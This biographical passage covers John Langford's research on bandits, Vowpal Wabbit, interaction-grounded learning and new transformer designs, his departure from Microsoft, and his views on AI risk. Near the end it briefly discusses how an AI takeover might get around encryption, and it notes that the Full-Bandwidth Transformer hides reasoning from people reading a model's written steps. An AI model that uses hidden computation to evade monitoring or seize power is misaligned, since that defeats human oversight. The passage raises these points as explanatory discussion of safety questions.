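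Now suppose the site has 500 young visitors and 500 older ones. It shows B to half of the young visitors, who click 50 times, and to a tenth of the older ones, who click once. The raw click rate is 51 out of 300, or 17 per cent. Weighting gives $(50/0.5+1/0.1)/1000$, or 11 per cent, which is the rate to expect if everybody saw B.

The method fails if the site never showed B to some group, because there is no data to reweight. It is also unreliable when the probability of showing B is very small. At 0.01, B would appear about ten times in 1,000 visits, and a single extra click would move the estimate by ten percentage points. Wrongly recorded probabilities also bias the result.

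Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, reduced these problems by adding a model $\hat{r}$ that predicts the reward of each action. Statisticians had used the idea since the 1970s, though not for learning policies. The estimate starts from the model's prediction for every visit and corrects it wherever the log has a matching action:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\hat{r}(x_t,\pi(x_t))+\frac{(r_t-\hat{r}(x_t,a_t))\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}}{p_t}\right]$$

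In the first example, a model that predicts a click rate of 8 per cent for B would predict 80 clicks from 1,000 visits. It would predict 16 clicks on the 200 visits where B appeared, but the site got 20. Each of the four extra clicks counts five times, which adds 20 to the 80 and brings the estimate back to 10 per cent.

The estimator is "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is proportional to the product of their errors. With a model that is two percentage points too low and probabilities off by a tenth, the bias is 0.2 points, compared with two points for the model alone and one for inverse propensity scoring. The gain in precision can be much smaller. In the example, if all visitors have a 10 per cent chance of clicking, the standard error falls only from 2.2 to 2.1 points, because most of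 the noise comes from the clicks themselves.

Dudík and colleagues tested the method on nine standard classification datasets, revealing the result of only one randomly chosen label for each example. On letter recognition, with 26 classes, the typical error of the estimate fell from 4.9 to 3.0 percentage points, while on one set of handwritten digits it didn't change. The benefit was larger when they used the estimates for training. On the same digits, one learner got 64 per cent wrong with inverse propensity scores and 9 per cent with doubly robust ones. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) extends the method to policies that change as they learn. The extension adds a small bias that the user can control.

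### Vowpal Wabbit

Vowpal Wabbit implements much of this research in one program. It learns online, meaning it reads one example, makes a prediction and adjusts its weights before reading the next. It never has to hold the whole dataset in memory, so it can learn from very large files or from a stream of clicks.

Feature hashing limits the size of the model too. A text model may need a weight for every word and every pair of words, and normally keeps a dictionary of where each weight is stored. Vowpal Wabbit instead computes each weight's position with a hash function, which turns any string into a number that looks random but is always the same for that string. A table with $2^{24}$ positions holds about 17 million weights, however many features the data has. Some features get the same position and share a weight, which does little harm if the table is large enough. Running on 1,000 machines,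 Vowpal Wabbit has learned from a dataset of a trillion features in an hour. Cover trees, Langford's separate work on fast nearest-neighbour search, need only a valid measure of distance between points, so they also work on data such as strings of text.

The system's other distinctive feature is its stack of learning reductions. Suppose a program has to choose among eight options, and some mistakes are worse than others. The Filter Tree, which Langford developed with Beygelzimer and Pradeep Ravikumar, reduces this choice to a knockout tournament of seven matches, each a yes-or-no problem for an ordinary classifier. Training starts with the first round, and only the predicted winners go on to the next. To choose, the program starts at the final and works back down, so it needs three yes-or-no answers instead of seven.

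For a contextual bandit, Vowpal Wabbit uses the logged probabilities to estimate the loss of every action, then passes the problem to a method for choosing among options with different losses. A better basic classifier can improve every method built on it. Much of Langford's theoretical work on reductions is about how the basic classifier's errors affect those methods, since small errors could add up and make the final result useless.

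Vowpal Wabbit also supports active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which examples people should label. Langford and his co-authors proved that active learning is possible in the same noisy settings as supervised learning.

The project is still active. Version 9.11.6 came out on 23 September 2026, and by June releasealert.dev's *vowpal wabbit* listed 136 releases and about 8,700 stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like. Vowpal Wabbit remains best suited to fast predictions from many simple features, as in advertising and recommendation.

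### The Decision Service at Microsoft

Companies that tried contextual bandits on live products often collected the data incorrectly. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) described failures they had run into and the system they built to prevent them, the Multiworld Testing Decision Service. The name refers to testing many policies on one log. They calculated that testing a billion policies this way takes only as much data as 21 A/B tests, in which a site shows each version to a separate share of its visitors.

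The service recorded the context, the action and the action's probability when it made each decision. It then waited a fixed time for the reward, trained a model with Vowpal Wabbit and sent the model back to the application. The fixed wait mattered because some articles get clicks faster than others, and would look better than they are if the system learned from each click immediately. For exploration, the service offered $\epsilon$-greedy and more advanced methods, including a theoretically optimal one that Langford had published with five co-authors in 2014.

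Editors sometimes locked a story in place on the homepage of MSN, Microsoft's news portal. A log might then pair the editors' choice with the probability of the algorithm's choice. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated this error for 10 per cent of the decisions, a policy's estimated performance differed by a factor of three between training and testing. When they simulated accidentally including the chosen action among the input features, the factor was 8.7.

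MSN compared the service with its editors' ordering, which had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning. Clicks rose by more than 25 per cent in one part of the homepage over two weeks, and by 5.3 per cent in another part with ten times the traffic. If both parts started with similar click rates, the combined gain was about 7 per cent. MSN made the service the default for logged-in users in early 2016. The media site Complex saw a gain of over 30 per cent against its editors' picks. TrackRevenue, which chooses landing pages for ads inside apps, earned 18 per cent more than with a bandit that ignored context. That comparison is the closest to the Yahoo one. The paper's summary figures are inconsistent (the abstract gives 25 to 30 per cent for clicks, and the introduction gives 14 to 25 per cent across all deployments), so the separate results are a better guide.

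MSN set the service to pick an article at random a third of the time. That is a lot of exploration, but news goes stale quickly. A policy trained on one day's data got 73 per cent as many clicks as a freshly trained one the next day, and 46 per cent as many the day after.

The service also had a customer inside Microsoft's cloud business, which had to decide how long to wait for an unresponsive machine before giving up on it. The existing rule was always to wait ten minutes, so the team could tell from the old logs what would have happened with any shorter wait, as in supervised learning. The team estimated that a learned policy would cut wasted time by 19 per cent. Once the service started giving up on machines early, nobody would know whether they would have recovered, and this would become a bandit problem.

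By May 2019 this line of work had become a product, Azure Cognitive Services Personalizer, according to Microsoft Research's *Reinforcement learning for the real world* (2019). Customers could no longer set up new instances after 20 September 2023, according to Microsoft's *Personalizer documentation*, which gives 1 October 2026 as the product's retirement date. That date was about five weeks before Langford announced that he had left.

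### Interaction-Grounded Learning

A bandit needs a reward such as a click, but many situations don't provide one. A smart speaker may pick up its owner's sighs or muttering with no indication of which sounds mean approval. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) asked when a learner could work out both what the feedback means and what to do. In each round the learner sees a context $x$, takes an action $a$ and receives feedback $y$, which might be a sound or a brain signal. The reward $r$ is 0 or 1, and the learner never sees it.

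It has to find a policy $\pi$ and a decoder $\psi$ that turns feedback into an estimated reward. Simply maximising the estimated reward doesn't work, because a decoder that treats all feedback as praise would win. The learner instead maximises the gain over a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random. If $V(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward and $V(\pi,\psi)$ its decoded one, then

$$V(\pi,\psi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi)=\left(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\right)\Delta_\psi$$

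where $\Delta_\psi$ is how much higher the decoder scores feedback after a success than after a failure. A decoder that always praises has $\Delta_\psi=0$ and gains nothing.

The equation holds only if, once the reward is fixed, the context and action make no further difference to the feedback. The feedback also has to carry some information about the reward, and random actions have to fail often enough. Without that last condition, the learner could choose a reversed solution, which pairs the worst policy with a decoder that mistakes failure for success. With ten possible answers, a random guess is right 10 per cent of the time, so the reversed solution gains at most 0.1 and the correct one up to 0.9. With two answers, both can gain 0.5 and the learner cannot tell them apart.

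In the main experiment, the learner had to name handwritten digits. It saw a picture of a 1 if it was right and a 0 if it was wrong, but was not told which picture meant a correct answer. After 60,000 examples it reached 82.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.6 per cent for a contextual bandit that saw the true reward and 90.6 per cent for supervised learning. The difference between the learner and the bandit was smaller than the variation between runs.

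Xie and colleagues proved that clustering the feedback can fail, although it would have solved that task. They described ten versions of the task, each with a different digit signaling success and the other nine signaling failure. If the learner guesses at random, every digit appears equally often in all ten versions, so the feedback alone doesn't show which digit means success. Using the contexts and actions as well solves the problem, because a good policy makes the success digit more common.

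The requirement that feedback depend only on the reward is hard to meet in practice. Brain signals, for example, also depend on what came just before, although researchers can remove some of this influence beforehand. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) relaxed the requirement to let the feedback contain the action, in any encoding. They tested their method on datasets made for supervised learning, so neither paper shows how well the idea works with people's gestures or brain signals. Vowpal Wabbit has included a form of Interaction-Grounded Learning since version 9.9.0, for users who have feedback but no reward function.

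## AI Frontiers, the break with Microsoft and his views on AI research

Langford had thought of language models as "really good autocomplete", but he changed his mind when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In *An AI Miracle Malcontent*, a blog post from that year, he called GPT-4 an "artificial savant", better than he was at summarising but more limited at spatial reasoning. He was unhappy with treating it as a miracle, because that gives no basis for predicting what comes next.

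He thought the model had got its knowledge by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, that a large, deep transformer could absorb it all, and that a little reinforcement learning had then made it something people could talk to. He suspected that OpenAI had chosen next-word prediction because simple objectives are easier to scale, and thought there might be room for a better one. He also expected memory, skill formation and decision-making to require substantial changes to the core algorithms, and he spent the next three years looking for such changes. Models have since improved a great deal in these areas with the transformer still at their centre, so his forecast now looks too strong.

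By then he doubted that anyone could do this kind of research alone. Langford recalled in 2026 that a clever idea pursued by one person was likely to arrive late, and likely to be unconvincing because one person could not build strong enough baselines (the existing systems that a new idea has to beat). He and several colleagues therefore organised AI Frontiers as a group within Microsoft Research. An earlier version of Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page dates the group's founding to October 2023.

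The group had about 50 people and was often very short of computing power. Much of its work was on agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. It produced AutoGen, a framework for coordinating agents, and Fara, a model that operates a computer. Langford and several others in New York wanted to give models new basic capabilities. AI Frontiers shared its code with the rest of Microsoft Research by default, including a pipeline for training small models from scratch. Langford knew of three other efforts to build such pipelines, none shared this way, which supports his view that the company's research needed more organisation.

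### From latent states to Next-Latent Prediction

The New York work grew out of a problem that contextual bandits leave out, which is that actions affect later situations. If each situation arrives as a camera image, the learner almost never sees the same image twice, so it can't learn what to do for each one separately. It needs a latent state, a smaller description that keeps what matters for the task. For a robot crossing a room, that may be only its position and heading, even though its camera may record millions of pixels.

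Langford lists papers on this problem from 2016 onwards. One method, which he published with Alex Lamb and others in 2023, shows a network two images taken several steps apart and trains it to predict the robot's first action in between. People walking past a window don't help it predict that action, so the network learns to ignore them. Langford describes his latest research programme as bringing such techniques to transformers.

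At each position in a text, a transformer computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and uses it to predict the next token. It can also look back at every earlier position, so the hidden state doesn't have to summarise the past. If a detective story mentions a shoe size on page one that matters on the last page, the model can look it up at the end, and the hidden states in between don't have to contain it. Looking back makes transformers powerful, but also lets them learn shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar problems.

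Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, gave the model a reason to summarise. Jayden Teoh did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research, and Langford is the last author. They wanted each hidden state $h_t$ to be a belief state, meaning that it predicts the future as well as the full history does:

$$P(X_{t+1:T}\mid h_t)=P(X_{t+1:T}\mid X_{1:t})$$

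where $X_{1:t}$ is the text so far and $X_{t+1:T}$ is the rest.

Their method, NextLat, trains a small second network alongside the transformer. This network receives $h_t$ and the next token, and has to predict the next hidden state. It can't look back at earlier text, so the transformer has to put whatever will matter later into $h_t$. For predictions one step ahead, the training loss at each position is

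$$-\log p(X_{t+1}\mid h_t)+\lambda_1\,\ell(h_{t+1},\hat{h}_{t+1})+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p(\cdot\mid h_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat{h}_{t+1})\right)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token. The second measures the distance between the real hidden state and the small network's prediction $\hat{h}_{t+1}$, and the third compares the token predictions that each state would produce. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the second and third terms. Training treats the real hidden state as a fixed target, which helps stop the transformer from making the task easy by giving every position a similar state.

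Teoh and colleagues proved that if both networks predict perfectly, $h_t$ must be a belief state. The hidden state gives the probabilities of the next token. Given that token, the small network produces the next hidden state, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end of the text. So $h_t$ determines the probability of every possible continuation. Real training is never perfect, and the theorem gives no estimate of how close it will come.

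The Belief State Transformer, an earlier design by Langford and others, has a similar guarantee but needs a second transformer. It trained at less than a third of NextLat's speed. NextLat was as fast as ordinary training when it predicted one step ahead, and developers can discard its extra network after training.

In one experiment, the models learned from 91 million random taxi journeys through Manhattan. On familiar routes, every model always predicted a legal turn. Teoh and colleagues then asked for journeys between unfamiliar pairs of places and replaced 75 per cent of each model's turns with random legal ones. The ordinary transformer completed a valid route 85 per cent of the time and NextLat 95 per cent. NextLat's hidden states also used about 53 dimensions, compared with the transformer's 160. But multi-token prediction, an existing method that trains a model to predict several tokens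 ahead, also reached 95 per cent and used about 58 dimensions. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from predicting further ahead, which both methods do.

NextLat and multi-token prediction differ more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Ordinary training solved 33.1 per cent of the puzzles. With predictions one step ahead, NextLat solved 54.8 per cent and multi-token prediction 39.2 per cent. With eight steps, they solved 58.7 and 57.3 per cent. NextLat's advantage is largest when the model predicts only a short way ahead, which is also when training takes the least compute.

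NextLat did best on a task designed to expose poor planning. The model is given the links in a star-shaped network and has to write the path from the centre to a given end point. Only the first step, choosing the right arm, is hard, because after that the model can follow the links. During ordinary training it is always given the correct earlier steps, so it learns to follow links but not to choose the right arm. NextLat was the only method that solved nearly every case on all three sizes of network.

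The gains on ordinary language were small. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 100 billion tokens. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 58.8 to 59.2 per cent with two-step predictions and did not rise with one-step predictions. Both versions were slightly worse at predicting the next token.

The practical benefit was faster generation, because the small network can draft several tokens with little computation and the transformer can then check them all at once. Generation was up to 3.3 times as fast as normal, and about 2.4 times as fast on computer code, although Teoh and colleagues chose the best draft length for each type of text. Multi-token prediction with the same two-step training reached about 1.7 times the normal speed.

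When Langford writes that NextLat "enables extrapolation", he is probably referring to another experiment, in which the task was to track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. After training on sequences of 12, the two-layer transformer failed on longer ones. The small network, running on its own with fewer than half as many parameters, was still more than 95 per cent accurate at 36. It can apply the same update as many times as needed, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Its training also avoided the step-by-step processing of sequences that makes older recurrent networks slow to train.

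### The Full-Bandwidth Transformer

That result led Langford and others to ask whether the transformer itself could work this way. When a normal transformer generates text, it chooses a token, feeds it back in at the bottom layer and discards the hidden state from its top layer. With a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, each choice carries at most 17 bits, whereas the hidden state in the new experiments was a list of 1,536 numbers. The model keeps results from its lower layers, but only the layers above them can use them. To run an intermediate result through all the layers again, the model has to output it as text.

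Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, feed the top hidden state back in along with the token:

$$u_t=W^H h_{t-1}\odot\sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the new input, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous top hidden state and $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents the chosen token. The model learns the matrices $W^H$ and $W^G$. The function $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. This adds less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to generate a token.

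Training is harder, because each input now depends on the previous hidden state, and a transformer is fast to train only if it can process a whole text at once. Wang and colleagues solved this by running the whole text through the model several times. The first pass is ordinary. In the second, each position receives the previous position's hidden state from the first pass, and the third pass uses the results of the second.

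They limited the extra computation to 28 per cent by using one pass for 75 per cent of training, two for 22 per cent and three for 3 per cent, an average of 1.28 passes. The model remained stable through 30 rounds of feedback, but without the three-pass training it became unstable when the feedback ran for longer than it had in training. They don't know exactly why three passes are enough.

The table gives scores after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The full-bandwidth model used three passes for a quarter of its initial training. The first two rows show the percentage of maths problems solved at the first attempt, and the other rows show the percentage of programming problems solved within three attempts.

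| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt processed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 |

Turning on the feedback improved all four scores without changing the model's weights. The model beat the trillion-token standard model on three of the four tests when it processed the prompt twice. Wang and colleagues summarise the benefit more cautiously, as roughly equal to training on 1.5 times as many tokens.

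Counting its extra passes, this version took about as much computation to train as a standard model would need for 600 billion tokens, so it did not clearly save computation. The trillion-token comparison would show a saving, but the lead on MATH-500 is only seven problems out of 500, and the standard model was trained with different settings. The stronger case for the method is that it gets more out of a limited supply of text and gives better answers with almost the same computation when it runs.

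The largest models had only a billion parameters, so these experiments don't show how well the method works at the size of leading commercial models. Before instruction tuning, the feedback did not consistently help on MATH-500. It often shortened the untuned model's written reasoning, as expected if some of the reasoning had moved into the hidden state, but this effect was weaker after tuning. Several other groups published similar designs in 2026, and Wang and colleagues see no reason for any one of them to do better than the others.

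The New York researchers also worked on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Their Dion series builds on Muon, an optimiser that evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. *Dion2* (2025) reduces the computation by doing this for only part of each weight matrix at a time. Langford calls the *Dion3* (2026) method an improved Muon.

### The move to Microsoft AI and his departure

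In August 2026 Microsoft was building its own frontier models. Ali Farhadi, the head of its Superintelligence team, called self-sufficiency a long-term mission in an interview with Foley (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026). In early September the company moved AI Frontiers from Microsoft Research to Microsoft AI, a much larger division. Langford says his group did not consent to the move.

Microsoft announced the move on 14 September in an update to Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page, where it also praised the lab's contributions to universities and open-source software. According to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft said on the page that the lab would continue its research on agents and models in the new division, and listed Ece Kamar as its director. The update came seven weeks before Langford's post, so it is not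 a direct answer to his criticisms.

In October Langford gave a keynote, "Research at AI Speed", at the Conference on Language Modeling, which COLM (2026) had scheduled for 6 to 9 October in San Francisco. He talked about the training pipeline that AI Frontiers had shared with the rest of Microsoft Research.

He announced his departure on 6 November. He saw a case for the merger, since each group was ahead of the other in some areas. But much of Microsoft AI's leadership had come from the start-up Inflection, and Langford described their philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". A group that only scales spends most of its effort collecting and refining data, which was very different from his team's work. He also felt that Microsoft AI did not really want his team.

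Langford accepted much of the case for scaling. Bigger models make better predictions, and he conceded that returns to scale are "far more predictable than returns to research" from a business perspective. But he objected to pursuing scale alone, which he called misdirected and "not fun". He thought people who find it hard to balance innovation and size often give up and choose one.

His main evidence came from experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. He wrote that they suggested a variant of the Full-Bandwidth Transformer might match a model twice its size. If so, he argued, the variant could halve the cost of training and running a model, in an industry with investments approaching a trillion dollars.

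Halving a model's size should reduce running costs fairly directly, since the smaller model needs about half the computation for each token. The saving on training may be smaller. If the variant needed as many extra passes as Wang and colleagues used, training a half-size model on the same text would still take 64 to 75 per cent as much computation as training the full-size one, though even that saving would be worth a great deal at this scale.

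It is still uncertain whether the gain holds up in much larger models. A company can predict fairly well what more computing power will give it, but a new design that works at a billion parameters may fail at a hundred billion. Neither NextLat nor the Full-Bandwidth Transformer had been shown to work at the larger scale, so Microsoft AI had reason to be cautious. But finding out requires trying such designs, and Langford says he could not get his innovations seriously considered there. If that is right, his criticism holds even if this idea fails. However, his is the only detailed account of those discussions.

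Langford talked to people at Microsoft Research about going back, but saw two obstacles. He did not want to work at a company where his research had no path to real use, and if he could not get it adopted from inside Microsoft AI, he had even less hope of doing so from outside it. He also thought Microsoft Research had broken its basic deal with researchers, that good work would lead to good things. In his view, his group had done good work and lost its place anyway. He expected this to keep happening until the research division's leaders organised themselves better.

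Langford found places for his team as best he could and left. He wrote that every other member of AI Frontiers' founding leadership seemed to have reached a similar conclusion. He declared the group "over", though EconoTimes noted that he might have meant the original group or the whole lab. He could still imagine Microsoft becoming attractive to researchers again under wiser leadership.

His next job is unconfirmed. One online biography lists Core Automation among his workplaces, but its text still places him at Microsoft. According to Sacra's *Core Automation* profile, the company is a San Francisco research lab, founded in 2026 and led by Jerry Tworek, that aims to automate work, starting with research. Langford's farewell post does not name a new employer, and his CV still listed his Microsoft job as current on 19 November.

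### His views on the dangers of AI

Langford also discussed the risks of AI in his 2023 post on GPT-4. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had recently warned that AI could kill everyone, but Langford doubted that this would happen in the next several years. He saw no path to human extinction from GPT-4, because it had many limitations and relied on the "borrowed intelligence of the internet". He also thought that wiping out humanity would be suicidal for an AI. Both arguments were about the systems of the time, and he wrote that the longer term needed more thought.

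He was more worried about drones, which were already making the war in Ukraine deadlier. He thought they could become far more lethal without outlandish advances, and he favoured work on defences and limits on their use. He could also imagine AI doing almost all present-day jobs within a decade or two, with most people unable to learn new skills fast enough to remain economically useful. Economists often reply that earlier machines created new jobs. Langford cited his daughter's observation that children already need more and more schooling to become capable members of society. He thought the change might be inevitable and that society was unprepared for it.

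In *An AI Miracle Malcontent* he also doubted that a superintelligence could suddenly take over the world, because even it might be unable to break strong encryption. This is not very reassuring, since attackers often get around encryption by stealing passwords or exploiting faulty software. His broader point, that the main thing to watch for was "excessive concentrations of power without oversight", doesn't depend on the encryption argument. Large organisations can already do things that no individual can, and he proposed starting from the ways societies keep them useful and improving those.

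His own later research makes it harder for developers to spot signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the Full-Bandwidth Transformer does more of its computation between the written steps, where a reader can't see it. They suggest that future researchers build tools to monitor the model's hidden states directly.
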